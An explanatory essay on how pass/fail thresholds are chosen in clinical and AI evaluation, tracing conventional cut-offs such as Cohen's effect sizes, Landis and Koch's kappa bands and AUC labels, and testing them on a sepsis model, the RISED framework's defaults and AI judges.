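# Pass/fail thresholds in AI evaluation: borrowed from the literature or calibrated for the use

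## What is a pass/fail threshold, and in what ways can one be chosen?

A pass/fail threshold is a number that an evaluator compares with a measured score to decide whether a system is good enough for some use. Engineers and diagnostic laboratories have long used such thresholds, and people who evaluate AI systems now do too. For example, they may require a model to reach a correlation of at least 0.70 or an error rate under 5% on a set of test cases. They usually state how they computed the score, but the threshold is often harder to explain, because many evaluators take it from an earlier paper, clinical custom or the settings of a software package.

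*RISED* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026), a framework for checking clinical decision-support systems before hospitals use them, provides default limits that apply when a user sets no others. It calls these defaults "literature-grounded starting values" and asks users to recalibrate them. The EU AI Act gives no number for accuracy. Its *Recital 74* asks for an "appropriate level of accuracy" in light of a system's intended purpose, and *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026) found no adopted standard, guideline or case law that clarifies the phrase.

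### From a concern to a verdict

Consider a model that warns hospital staff of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Every fifteen minutes it gives each patient a score from 0 to 100, and clinicians receive an alert when the score reaches a set level. Epic Systems, a maker of hospital record software, sells such a model, and Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested its second version on 227,091 patient encounters in four US health systems. Figures close to theirs for the University of Michigan, scaled to 1,000 patients, look like this:

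| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 24 | 163 | 187 |
| No alert | 16 | 797 | 813 |
| Total | 40 | 960 | 1,000 |

An evaluation starts from what people care about, which methodologists call the construct. Here it is something like timely warning for patients with sepsis, without so many false alarms that staff stop paying attention. Nobody can measure that directly, so the evaluator picks a measurable quantity, called a metric, to stand in for it.

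Several metrics can be calculated from the table. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition whom the model flags, here 24 of 40, or 0.60. Specificity is the share of patients without the condition whom the model does not flag, here 797 of 960, or 0.83. Prevalence is the share of all patients who have the condition, here 4%. The positive predictive value is the share of alerts that are correct, here 24 of 187, or 13%, and it depends heavily on prevalence. If 100 of the 1,000 patients had sepsis and sensitivity and specificity stayed the same, there would be 60 true alerts and 153 false ones, and the positive predictive value would rise to 28%.

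The AUC, or area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not depend on an alert level. It is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. Suppose two patients with sepsis score 30 and 12, and three without it score 20, 10 and 5. There are six ways to pair a patient with sepsis with one without it. The patient with sepsis has the higher score in five of them, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83.

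Three more statistics recur in evaluation frameworks:

- **Kappa** is the agreement between two raters after subtracting the agreement expected by chance. Two doctors review 100 alerts, agree on 80, and each call half of the alerts justified. Chance alone would make them agree on 50, so kappa is (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.60. If each doctor called 90 of the 100 justified, chance would give 82 agreements, and the same 80 would put kappa slightly below zero.
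- **Correlation** runs from −1 to 1 and describes how closely two quantities rise and fall together, either along a straight line (Pearson's version) or in rank order (Spearman's).
- A **standardised effect size** is the difference between two group averages divided by the spread within the groups. If patients with sepsis average 30 points and the others 20, with a standard deviation of 20 points, the effect size is 0.5.

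The choice of metric and the unit it applies to can matter more than any later choice of threshold. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) scored the Epic model in two ways on the same hospital stays. The AUC was 0.86 when they used the peak score from each stay, but 0.62 when they judged the predictions hour by hour, as clinicians see them. A hospital that required an AUC of at least 0.80 would accept the model on the first analysis and reject it on the second.

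Whatever the metric, a score from a sample of patients is an estimate. Evaluators express its uncertainty as a confidence interval, a range built by a method that would capture the true value in a chosen share of repeated samples, such as 95%. For a proportion p among n patients, a rough 95% interval is p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). If the model does not flag 166 of 200 patients without sepsis, its specificity is 0.83 and the interval runs from about 0.78 to 0.88. With more than 30,000 such patients at Michigan, Wong and colleagues got an interval of 0.83 to 0.84. They used bootstrapping, which means drawing many new samples (1,000 in their case) from the existing records and recomputing the metric for each.

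Such an interval accounts only for random variation between samples of similar patients. The AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 across the four health systems, a far larger difference than the uncertainty at any one site, where the interval extended about 0.01 either way.

The acceptance threshold is the value that the metric must reach, or stay under, for the system to pass. A hypothetical example is a specificity of 0.85 with sensitivity held at 0.60. The threshold alone does not settle the outcome, because someone also has to decide how to handle uncertainty. The International Organization of Legal Metrology's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012) describes a conformity test as measuring, comparing and deciding on an action, with a decision rule stated beforehand. *Decision rules and statements of conformity* (2024), from the UK accreditation body UKAS, agrees and warns that if a laboratory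 accepts every measured value up to the limit, a value exactly at the limit carries a 50% risk of a wrong decision.

Bellibatlu and colleagues use a rule with three outcomes. A system passes if the whole confidence interval lies on the good side of the threshold and fails if the whole interval lies on the bad side. If the interval contains the threshold, the result is inconclusive and the evaluator needs more data. With the illustrative threshold of 0.85, the Michigan result fails and the Oregon Health & Science University result, with an interval of 0.88 to 0.89, passes. The sample of 200 is inconclusive, although its point estimate is the same as Michigan's. To pass with 200 patients, the model would have to leave at least 179 of them unflagged, a measured specificity of about 0.90. Metrologists call the 0.85 a tolerance limit, which bounds the true value, and the 0.90 an acceptance limit,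 which bounds the measured value. In an AI framework that uses intervals, the acceptance threshold corresponds to the tolerance limit, despite its name.

### Numbers that look like acceptance thresholds

The sepsis model also has an operating threshold, the score at which it sends an alert. Moving this threshold changes which patients trigger alerts, and with them the model's sensitivity and specificity, whereas moving the acceptance threshold can change only the verdict on the model. Wong and colleagues needed an alert score of 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta to reach a sensitivity of 0.60. Epic recommends 25 for a first evaluation, according to Tuttle and colleagues, and health systems then choose their own score after local tests.

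*Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models* (Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the effect of the operating threshold with ADNEX, a model that estimates the risk that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Raising the threshold from 6% to 50% risk lowers the model's sensitivity from 0.98 to 0.76 and raises its specificity from 0.61 to 0.90. A requirement on sensitivity alone therefore rules out very little, since a developer can meet it by lowering the operating threshold until enough patients are flagged. *Targeted test evaluation* (Korevaar, Gopalakrishna and colleagues, 2019) makes the same point about diagnostic tests and recommends setting minimum values for sensitivity and specificity together.

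A significance level, set at 0.05 by convention, caps how often a statistical test will reject a null hypothesis that is true. It determines how much evidence researchers require, not how good the system must be. The usual null hypothesis is that a test does no better than chance. Korevaar and colleagues consider this unhelpful for a diagnostic test on its way into practice, because researchers normally know by then that it beats chance. They prefer to test against a minimum derived from the intended use. The sensitivity and specificity required can differ widely. For example, a triage test with a specificity of only 0.30 may be useful if its sensitivity is 0.999. Significance levels and pass/fail thresholds are easy to confuse when they have the same value. RISED uses 0.05 as the significance level, as the cap on the share of patients whose yes/no decision flips when the same facts are recorded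 differently, and as the largest permitted gap in AUC between patient groups.

Verbal labels can also be mistaken for pass/fail thresholds. Researchers attach words such as "small", "medium" and "large" to ranges of an effect size, or "substantial" to a range of kappa. These words describe where a value falls on a scale, but they don't establish that the value is enough for a particular job. They are also used loosely. Bellibatlu and colleagues describe the same correlation of 0.70 as at least "moderate" in one passage and as "strong" in another.

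The word "calibration" also has two meanings in this field. A model's probabilities are calibrated when predicted risks match observed frequencies, so that among 100 women to whom the model assigns a 30% risk of cancer, about 30 have it. Calibrating an acceptance threshold means setting or checking it with observations that bear on the intended use, and recalibrating it means setting it anew for a particular use. The two are independent, so a model can produce excellent probabilities while its evaluators judge it by a threshold nobody has examined. RISED involves both meanings, because it sets a threshold for the calibration error of a model's probabilities (at most 0.10 in any patient group) and users are supposed to recalibrate that threshold for their own use.

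### What a threshold can rest on

A threshold can be justified by convention, either because the number is in common use or because a respected body has agreed on it. *Diagnostic accuracy of active pulmonary tuberculosis screening during detention admission*, a systematic review of screening in prisons and other places of detention, takes its minimum of 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity from a 2014 World Health Organization consensus meeting. A threshold taken from published conventions or earlier studies is called literature-grounded.

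A threshold can also be chosen by considering the consequences of errors. Korevaar and colleagues describe a study of children with sore throats, in which researchers wanted a rule to distinguish streptococcal infection, which calls for antibiotics, from viral infection, which does not. About 35 of every 100 children have the streptococcal kind, so a rule with the minimum sensitivity of 85% leads to 30 correct prescriptions. The researchers decided to tolerate at most 40 prescriptions per 100 children, compared with 60 or more in existing practice. This allowed 10 unnecessary prescriptions among the 65 children without the infection, which gives a minimum specificity of 85%. One of the rules they tested met both minimums on its point estimates, but they did not accept it because its confidence intervals extended below the minimums. Formulas that weigh the two kinds of error directly against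 each other extend this reasoning about consequences.

The third ground is observed data, such as how well current practice performs or how much a quantity varies naturally. Laboratory medicine has a formal scheme that includes this ground, agreed at a conference in Milan and summarised in *Internal quality control*. Ideally, a limit on analytical error should be based on how the error affects patient care, but that effect is hard to establish, so laboratories more often use biological variation or, failing that, the best performance technically achievable. *Evaluation of Measurement Uncertainty in Clinical Chemistry* describes one laboratory that based its limits for total cholesterol and glucose on patient outcomes and all the others on biological variation. The resulting limits differ widely, with a desirable uncertainty of 0.27% for sodium and 10.5% for bilirubin.

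Thresholds often combine these grounds. In the sore-throat study, the 85% sensitivity came from expert opinion in earlier papers, the 35% prevalence from a meta-analysis, and the specificity from the cap on prescriptions.

Observed data alone are not enough to choose a threshold, though. Among the same 1,000 patients, the sepsis model makes 179 errors (16 missed cases and 163 false alerts). Switching it off would produce only 40 errors, all missed cases, and raise accuracy from 82% to 96%. Hardly anyone would accept that as a reason to switch it off, because accuracy treats a missed case of sepsis as no worse than a needless alert. Using the model is better than switching it off if catching one case outweighs more than about seven false alerts (163 / 24 = 6.8). Whether it does depends on how a delay affects patients, how busy the staff are and how much weight people give to each, and more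 patient records would not settle the last of these.

Apparently neutral statistical procedures depend on the same judgement. For ADNEX, a threshold of 31% minimises misclassifications, but Wynants and colleagues point out that this is a sensible choice only if both kinds of error are equally harmful. When they treat the benefit of finding a cancer as 16 times the harm of a false positive, the threshold drops to 6% on the same data.

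Basing a threshold on human performance also requires someone to choose which humans to use as the standard and how far short of it a system may fall. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues ask whether a model that detects melanoma, a skin cancer, should match the average dermatologist or the best one. They suggest that a model replacing specialist check-ups should outperform dermatologists, while one that only supplements visits to a general practitioner might acceptably do less well. Measurements can establish how accurate dermatologists are, but not how accurate the model should be. OIML treats the choice of limits as a matter of "business or policy decisions" and leaves it to others, though the rest of its guide is about calculating the risks of wrong decisions.

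## Where do the conventional numbers come from, and what were they meant for?

Using a conventional threshold takes the least work, because an evaluator only has to cite a number that others already use. Many of these numbers go back to a few textbooks and articles from the 1960s, 1970s and 1980s. These works proposed them for particular tasks, and most included warnings that later users have tended to leave out.

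### Cohen's small, medium and large effects

The psychologist Jacob Cohen used definitions of "small", "medium" and "large" effects in a 1962 survey of the studies in one volume of a psychology journal. He wanted to know their power, which is the probability that a study will detect the effect it is looking for. Power depends on the true size of the effect, which nobody knew, so Cohen assumed three sizes and calculated the power for each. For medium effects it averaged 0.48, so a typical study was about as likely to miss such an effect as to find it.

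Cohen (1988), in *Statistical Power Analysis for the Behavioral Sciences*, gave the values that most people now cite for small, medium and large effects. They are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 for d, the standardised difference between two groups, and 0.10, 0.30 and 0.50 for a correlation. Researchers can use them to choose a sample size when planning a study. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference d at the 0.05 significance level, each of two equal groups needs roughly 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² people, where 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the 80%. That is about 392 people per group for a small effect, 63 for a medium one and 25 for a large one. *A power primer* (1992), a short article by Cohen, condenses the method and lists the sample sizes for 80% power at these three levels.

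Cohen preferred researchers to do without the labels "small", "medium" and "large" if they could, and he expected them to start from real units when a measure was familiar. In one of his examples, a psychologist studies a treatment for an inherited form of intellectual disability, and the patients' IQs have a standard deviation of 12.5 points. If the psychologist wants to detect a gain of 10 points, the effect size d is 10 / 12.5, or 0.8. Cohen meant the labels for new measures whose spread was not yet known, and recommended them "only when no better basis for estimating the ES [effect size] index is available".

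He also called the definitions arbitrary and said they reflected a subjective average of the effects that behavioural scientists encounter. He illustrated them with differences in girls' heights, which he classed as small between ages 15 and 16, medium between 14 and 18, and large between 13 and 18. He argued that all conventions are arbitrary and need only be reasonable. But he complained about researchers who applied conventions too rigidly, treating a result at the 0.06 significance level as if it had been at 0.50.

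The labels caught on faster than power analysis, the method they belonged to. Cohen reported in 1988 that two colleagues had gone through 54 articles from a 1984 volume of a psychology journal and found two that mentioned power and none that calculated it.

Cohen proposed single values to assume before a study, and later users turned them into ranges for grading results. *Improving statistical reporting in psychology* (Schubert, Steinhilber and colleagues, 2025) uses them both ways in a model write-up of an imaginary memory experiment. The experimenters plan their sample size around a medium effect of 0.50, as Cohen intended, and then describe a measured decline of 0.68 as medium to large. That description gives readers a rough idea of how the decline compares with other findings in psychology (researchers have since compiled norms for particular fields), but not of whether a decline of that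 size would matter to anyone.

A label can also change while the average difference stays the same. Cohen describes an ability test on which men and women differ by 4 points on average, with a standard deviation of 16 points in each group. For unrelated men and women, d is 4 / 16, or 0.25. Comparing brothers with their sisters removes the variation between families, which lowers the effective standard deviation to 12 and raises d to 0.33. A team evaluating an AI model can likewise choose to test it on a more uniform set of patients, which will produce a larger d from the same average difference in scores.

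The same effect can also get a different label depending on the statistic. For two groups of equal size, Cohen converts d into a correlation between group membership and outcome with the formula r = d / √(d² + 4). A d of 0.8, which counts as large, becomes a correlation of 0.37, well below the 0.50 that counts as large for correlations. Cohen noticed this and wrote that he would not ordinarily consider a correlation of 0.37 large.

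### Agreement and reliability

The most familiar labels for agreement between raters come from a 1977 article by the biostatisticians Richard Landis and Gary Koch. They called a kappa below zero poor and divided the range from 0 to 1 into five equal bands: slight (up to 0.20), fair (up to 0.40), moderate (up to 0.60), substantial (up to 0.80) and almost perfect. They wanted labels for discussing one example, in which neurologists had classified patients by the certainty of a multiple sclerosis diagnosis, and they said the divisions were arbitrary.

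Forty-six years later, *Digital physiotherapy assessment vs conventional face-to-face physiotherapy assessment* (Bernhardsson, Larsson and colleagues, 2023) listed the same bands among "established cut-offs" and used them to judge whether a physiotherapist on a video call reaches the same findings as one in the room. Its table also applies the kappa bands to raw percentage agreement, although the two measures can differ greatly. In the earlier example, two doctors each call 90 of 100 alerts justified and agree on 80. Their percentage agreement of 0.80 would count as substantial, but their kappa of −0.11 would count as poor.

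The same gap appears in real data. *Reliability and validity of a nutrition and physical activity environmental self-assessment* (Benjamin, Neelon and colleagues, 2007) compared what the directors of 69 child care centres reported about food and exercise with what researchers found there. On sugar-sweetened drinks the two matched in 93.7% of cases, but kappa was only 0.26, presumably because nearly all centres gave the same answer and chance alone would produce many matches. On support for physical activity they matched in 35.4% of cases, and weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses, was 0.28. Both results are "fair" on Landis and Koch's scale, but the 95% confidence interval for the drinks question ran from −0.12 to 0.64, which takes in at least part of five of the scale's six bands.

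The label also depends on how chance agreement is defined. Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix (2025), in *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, work through a hypothetical case in which two obstetricians read 20 recordings of fetal heart rate and agree on 17. One can define chance agreement as the agreement that two fair coins would produce, or give each doctor a weighted coin that comes up "abnormal" as often as that doctor says it. The choice hardly matters in this case, since kappa is 0.70 with fair coins and 0.69 with weighted ones. For the 100 alerts, however, switching from weighted to fair coins raises kappa from −0.11 to 0.60, which changes the label for the same two doctors' agreement from poor to moderate.

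Klaus Krippendorff, a specialist in content analysis (the systematic coding of texts and broadcasts), set stricter limits for alpha, his own coefficient, which resembles kappa. He advised researchers to rely on data with an alpha of at least 0.800 and to draw only tentative conclusions from data between 0.667 and 0.800. He added that the right limit depends on the consequences of a wrong conclusion, and that it should be far higher when lives are at stake.

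For the two obstetricians, the observed disagreement is 0.15 and the disagreement expected by chance is about 0.48, so Krippendorff's alpha is 1 − 0.15 / 0.48, or 0.69. This counts as substantial agreement under Landis and Koch's bands, but Krippendorff would permit only tentative conclusions. The table that Bernhardsson and colleagues use labels any value of 0.67 or higher "acceptable" and omits the restriction to tentative conclusions.

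Cronbach's alpha, a different statistic with a similar name, describes how consistently the items of a questionnaire measure the same thing. People usually trace the minimum of 0.70 to the psychologist Jum Nunnally, whose textbook *Psychometric Theory* recommended it in 1978 for the early stages of research. The 1967 edition had accepted 0.50 to 0.60. For decisions about individuals, Nunnally wanted at least 0.90 and preferably 0.95.

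The standard error of one person's score is the test's standard deviation multiplied by √(1 − alpha). If the standard deviation is 15 points, an alpha of 0.70 gives a standard error of 8.2 points, and a 95% interval extends about 16 points either side of the person's score. With an alpha of 0.90, it extends about 9 points. Much of this error averages out when researchers compare large groups, but a clinician who acts on one patient's score has no such averaging to reduce it. A clinical framework that borrowed Nunnally's 0.70 would be using the figure for exploratory research, even though the same textbook recommends a higher one for decisions about individuals.

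The value 0.70 appears in the scales for many statistics, but its label varies. In Bernhardsson and colleagues' table, it is substantial for kappa, acceptable for Krippendorff's alpha, and on the line between questionable and acceptable for Cronbach's alpha. For the intraclass correlation, which describes agreement on continuous measurements, the table includes two published scales; 0.70 is acceptable on one and fair to moderate on the other.

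### AUC

The labels for AUC have a murkier history. White, Parsons and colleagues (2023), in *Evidence of questionable research practices in clinical prediction models*, whose main subject is how researchers chase these numbers, say that the thresholds have no clear origin and no scientific basis. They put the steps at 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 down to a preference for certain digits. They also quote three scales from the medical literature, which contradict one another:

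| AUC | Scale A | Scale B | Scale C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.6 | no label | failed | no label |
| 0.6 to 0.7 | no label | poor | acceptable |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | acceptable | fair | fair |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | excellent | good | good |
| Above 0.9 | outstanding | excellent | excellent |

An AUC of 0.85 is excellent on scale A and good on the other two. "Acceptable" starts at 0.7 on scale A but at 0.6 on scale C, where it ranks below "fair". A systematic review, *Risk prediction models for postoperative delirium in elderly patients with hip fracture*, counts everything from 0.7 up as good. White and colleagues found an abstract that called AUCs under 0.75 excellent.

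These differences could affect the verdict on a real product. Tuttle and colleagues got an AUC of 0.62 for the Epic sepsis model when they judged its predictions hour by hour. A hospital that required "acceptable" discrimination could approve the model under scale C but would have to reject it under scale A, and the model would rate as "poor" on scale B.

Scale B looks like American school marks, where 90% earns an A and anything under 60% fails. AUC fits that system poorly because a model that ranks at random scores 0.5, not zero. A model with an AUC of 0.7 is only two fifths of the way from chance to perfect ranking.

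The AUC labels are also inconsistent with Cohen's. If the scores of patients with and without a disease follow two bell curves of equal width, a difference of d = 0.8 between the averages corresponds to an AUC of about 0.71. That difference is large by Cohen's labels but only fair on scales B and C. An AUC of 0.9 requires a difference of about 1.8 standard deviations, more than twice Cohen's threshold for a large effect.

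White and colleagues cite an earlier review of the labels in 58 papers, which recommended that researchers report AUCs without labels. That advice seems right, and would even if everyone agreed on one scale, because AUC doesn't account for how common the condition is, where the operating threshold lies or how much harm each kind of error does.

### A clinical cut-off tied to outcomes

Some clinical cut-offs rest on evidence about what happens to patients. Doctors can diagnose diabetes when a patient's HbA1c is 6.5% or more. HbA1c is the share of haemoglobin that has glucose attached, and it reflects average blood sugar over the previous two to three months. An international expert committee recommended the limit in 2009 after looking at how often people with different HbA1c levels had retinopathy, which is damage to the retina from prolonged high blood sugar. In pooled data on about 28,000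 people, moderate retinopathy was rare at low levels and became more common from about 6.5%.

The committee still had to use judgement, because the pooled analysis grouped people in steps of half a percentage point and so could not have singled out 6.4% or 6.6%. The committee acknowledged that the limit does not absolutely divide normal blood sugar from diabetes. It also weighed the cost and stigma of a mistaken diagnosis against the consequences of a late one.

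People can use evidence to argue about this limit. Someone who thinks that 6.5% is too high can look for retinopathy among people at 6.0%. No comparable observation could show that substantial agreement begins at a kappa of 0.61, or that a good model begins at an AUC of 0.8. The phrase "clinical convention" covers both kinds of number, so users of a framework that appeals to convention have to find out which kind it uses.

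### The sources behind RISED's defaults

Bellibatlu and colleagues say published clinical conventions inform RISED's defaults "where applicable". They give a basis for the main default in each of the framework's five dimensions, and these citations vary a good deal in what they support.

The easiest threshold to check is the minimum correlation of 0.70 between a model's scores and an independent measure of how much care patients need. Bellibatlu and colleagues cite Cohen for the claim that 0.70 is conventionally called a strong relationship. Cohen's highest label is "large", which he set at 0.50 for correlations. By his conversion formula, a correlation of 0.70 corresponds to a difference of almost two standard deviations between the means of two equally sized groups. The citation therefore doesn't support the threshold, and Cohen meant his 0.50 for planning sample sizes.

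The discrepancy affects whether a model passes. Bellibatlu and colleagues tested a model on simulated patients, measuring need by a count of other illnesses, and found a correlation of 0.60 (95% confidence interval 0.57 to 0.63). The whole interval lies below RISED's figure of 0.70 and above Cohen's 0.50, so the model would fail by the first and pass by the second. Neither outcome would delay deployment in this case, because RISED treats the correlation with need as a diagnostic and excludes it from the overall verdict.

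RISED also requires that fewer than 5% of yes/no decisions flip when the same facts are recorded differently. Bellibatlu and colleagues describe 5% as a common tolerance for decision errors in the validation of clinical prediction models, and cite a 2010 article by Steyerberg and colleagues on measuring the performance of such models. They don't point to a passage, so anyone relying on the figure would first have to find it in the article and check what it referred to. Even as they describe it, the tolerance is for disagreements between the model and the truth, whereas a flip is a disagreement between two decisions by the same model about the same patient. Bellibatlu and colleagues acknowledge that they adopted 5% as a sensible starting point.

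They make a weaker claim for 0.05, the largest permitted gap in AUC between patient groups, writing that it "reflects the spirit of" what the US Food and Drug Administration expects in its 2021 action plan on AI in medical devices. That wording does not mean that the agency set or proposed this limit. They add that the gap is consistent with defaults in fairness toolkits and cite AI Fairness 360, an open-source package for detecting bias, but do not say which of its defaults they mean.

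Another default allows at most 10% of decisions to flip when the operating threshold moves. Bellibatlu and colleagues simply assert that more than 10% is a substantial change, and cite Wynants and colleagues on "the non-arbitrary nature of threshold selection". Their reference list gives a 2015 article that, judging by its title, is a simulation study of sample size for prediction models in clustered data. They may have meant the 2019 article on myths about risk thresholds by Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues, which fits the description much better. That article would support choosing the operating threshold carefully, in light of the harms and benefits, but it would not justify capping the flip rate at 10%.

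Bellibatlu and colleagues cite a 2020 overview of clinical decision-support systems by Sutton and colleagues alongside their limit of 500 milliseconds on computing time. They say the limit reflects how quickly an interactive tool must refresh, and they call it generous. It applies to a whole batch of patients, whatever its size, so it allows about 8 milliseconds per patient for their smallest test set (61 patients) and 0.025 milliseconds for their largest clinical one (19,899 patients). The limit is meaningful to a hospital only if it knows how many patients its own screen displays at once.

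RISED has five further limits for which Bellibatlu and colleagues give no published basis at all:

- The rank order of patients before and after a change in recording must correlate above 0.95.
- The calibration error may not exceed 0.10 in any patient group.
- At most 15% of patients may have scores within 0.05 of the operating threshold.
- For at least 80% of patients, the feature that most influenced the score must be among the three most influential overall.
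- No group's average score may differ from its average need by more than 0.10.

All of these except the last help determine whether a system is judged ready. In these places, Bellibatlu and colleagues cite sources that explain the metrics or why they matter, but they give the numbers without further comment.

None of this contradicts what Bellibatlu and colleagues claim for their defaults, since they head the column of sources "informative, not derivational" and tell users to recalibrate. But readers could easily take "literature-grounded" as a stronger claim. A source cited beside a number may contain the data or reasoning that led to it, as the expert committee's report on HbA1c does, or it may only use a number that was already in circulation. For example, citing Bernhardsson and colleagues can support the claim that the kappa bands are popular but can't show that they are right.

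Many sources cited for a threshold discuss the subject without supporting the specific number. Along with Cohen, Bellibatlu and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Obermeyer and colleagues of an algorithm that steered Black patients away from extra care because it predicted spending instead of illness. The study is strong evidence that a mismatch between scores and need can harm people, and so that evaluators should measure it, but it doesn't show how high the correlation should be. Readers can check any such citation by asking whether the source would be evidence against a different number. The retinopathy data would be evidence against moving the HbA1c limit to 8%, but the harm that Obermeyer and colleagues documented is as compatible with a minimum correlation of 0.60 or 0.80 as with 0.70.

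## When is it reasonable to carry a threshold over from another field?

A threshold can be useful even when its original justification is weak. People who apply a familiar number argue that an evaluation needs some fixed number, and that a well-known one is the easiest to agree on. They rarely claim that anyone has proved the number right.

AI judges are a good test of this argument. An AI judge is a language model that grades another model's outputs, such as a chatbot's answers or the work of a coding agent (a system that edits and runs software on its own). Developers use judges because they have far more outputs than people could read. To check a judge, they ask people to label a sample of the outputs and calculate kappa between those labels and the judge's. Many then look up the result in Landis and Koch's bands.

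### The case for a borrowed number

One reason to borrow a threshold is that a number fixed in advance limits self-serving choices. Developers who see the score first can usually find a reason to call it good enough. In *ERRORQUAKE*, Wang (2026) registered success criteria before comparing the severity of 21 language models' errors. One robustness check required a rank correlation above 0.85. The result was 0.847, which Wang reported as a borderline failure but could easily have presented as a success if no number had been on record.

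Fixing the number early restrained Wang, and a team can do that whether it borrows the number or works it out. But a threshold fixed early can still be easy to meet. For example, another of Wang's criteria required at least three pairs of models with similar error rates but clearly different severity, and the analysis found 85.

A borrowed threshold has the advantage that the team did not set it, as with Landis and Koch's 0.61 for kappa. A derived threshold depends on the team's own estimates of harm and prevalence, and the team can shade each of them in its favour. The advantage is limited, because the team still chooses which convention to cite, and with kappa it can also raise the score by choosing which outputs to test on.

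A second premise, that a common threshold makes systems comparable, is doubtful when the systems do different tasks. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 134 studies and compared the kappas from ten of them. The lowest, 0.59, was for a judge of educational dialogues and personalised discharge summaries, and the highest, 0.88, was for a judge of medical image quality. The second judge isn't necessarily better, because the tasks differ and so, probably, does the share of bad outputs. A regulator with hundreds of applications might still want one threshold for everyone, if only to be even-handed. That would work if the regulator also supplied the test cases, but then most of the comparability would come from the shared cases.

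Borrowing a threshold also saves time. Looking up a band takes minutes, whereas asking doctors, engineers or users how a wrong verdict would affect them can be slow, and may not be worth doing for a low-stakes evaluation. Borrowing does not save the cost of labelling, because a team needs labels to calculate kappa in the first place. For *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of unrequested side effects in the work of coding agents, three annotators labelled 200 runs at $50 an hour. If each annotator spent six minutes on every run, the labels cost $3,000.

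Borrowing a threshold is most reasonable when a team has no local evidence about consequences. A hospital that has never used a chatbot can't know how often its patients would act on a bad answer. If it waits to find out, it may keep out a useful tool, or staff may start using one that nobody has checked. A provisional threshold at least prompts the hospital to check the tool. I think this justifies borrowing for decisions that are easy to reverse, such as whether a judge merits a larger trial.

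These premises would support a minimum kappa of 0.55 or 0.70 as well as they support 0.61. To defend a particular number, an evaluator has to show that the reasons for it also apply in the new setting.

### What has to match

Hospitals that took no part in the retinopathy studies can use the HbA1c limit of 6.5% because laboratories calibrate the test to a common reference, high blood sugar damages the retina in their patients too, and a missed diagnosis has similar consequences. When one of these conditions doesn't hold, doctors don't use the limit. For example, HbA1c comes out too low in patients whose red blood cells are unusually short-lived, so doctors rely on blood glucose instead.

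For a threshold to carry over, five things should be the same, or close enough that the differences don't matter: the metric, the construct, the population (including the prevalence of whatever the evaluator is looking for), the consequences of error, and the way of estimating the score. Evaluations that use AI judges can differ from the original setting on all five.

Even the metric's name can be misleading. Vanbelle and colleagues point out that Fleiss' kappa, which many researchers use for three or more raters, extends the two-rater coefficient Scott's pi rather than Cohen's kappa. Scott's pi assumes that all raters have the same tendency to say yes. The two coefficients often have similar values, but they diverge when one rater is much stricter than the others.

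The construct differs more. The neurologists in Landis and Koch's example were peers, and neither set of diagnoses counted as the truth. With an AI judge, developers usually treat the human labels as correct and want to know how accurate the judge is. Agreement also doesn't show whether the grading rule measures what people care about. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) gives the example of an automatic grader that accepts any answer containing the word "Paris" when the question is about the capital of France. This grader is perfectly consistent, but it would accept the wrong answer "Paris is not the capital; Madrid is".

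A good result may not hold when the population changes. Li and colleagues describe a study in which Claude Opus 4.6 checked medical concepts and reached a kappa of 0.78 against human annotators. When the researchers altered the concepts, the kappa fell to 0.24.

How much agreement is enough depends on what people will do with the grades. *Judging the Judges* (Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues, 2024) compared thirteen judges with human graders on nine models' answers to 400 trivia questions. The best judges, which are now old models, had a Scott's pi in the high 0.80s. The paper calls that excellent, yet these judges' overall marks for a model still differed from the human marks by up to 5 percentage points. Two weaker judges, one of them just a rule that looked for the reference answer in the text, had values of only 0.64 and 0.66 but ranked the nine models almost exactly as people did. A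 Scott's pi of 0.64 could therefore be enough for picking the best of nine models, while 0.88 could be too low for deciding whether a model's error rate is under 5%.

How a score is estimated can also move it across a boundary. Wang used two judges per answer and reports an intraclass correlation, a measure of reliability, of 0.374 for a single judge and 0.545 for the average of two. Wang interprets the higher value using a scale borrowed from the psychologist Domenic Cicchetti, on which values below 0.40 are poor and values from 0.40 to 0.59 are fair. The higher value is appropriate for Wang's analysis, which uses the averaged scores, but someone who ran only one of the judges could not rely on it. The choice of human reference also matters. In one study in Li and colleagues' review, a judge agreed with at least one expert in 83% of cases but with the majority of experts in only 51%.

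### The same judge on different outputs

Prevalence can change kappa a great deal even when the judge stays the same. Suppose a judge flags 90% of bad outputs (its sensitivity) and passes 90% of good ones (its specificity). A developer tests it on 1,000 outputs, half of them bad. The judge flags 450 bad outputs and 50 good ones. It is right 900 times, so raw agreement with the truth is 0.90. Because it flags half of the outputs and half are bad, chance agreement is 0.50, and kappa is (0.90 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.80.

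Now the developer uses the judge on 1,000 outputs from a better chatbot, 50 of which are bad. The judge flags 45 of these and 95 of the 950 good outputs. Raw agreement is still 0.90. But the judge flags 14% of the outputs and 5% are bad, so chance agreement is 0.05 × 0.14 + 0.95 × 0.86 = 0.824. Kappa is (0.90 − 0.824) / (1 − 0.824), or about 0.43.

| Share of outputs that are bad | Share the judge flags | Share of flags that are right | Kappa | Landis and Koch's label |
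|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 90% | 0.80 | substantial |
| 20% | 26% | 69% | 0.72 | substantial |
| 5% | 14% | 32% | 0.43 | moderate |
| 1% | 10.8% | 8% | 0.14 | slight |

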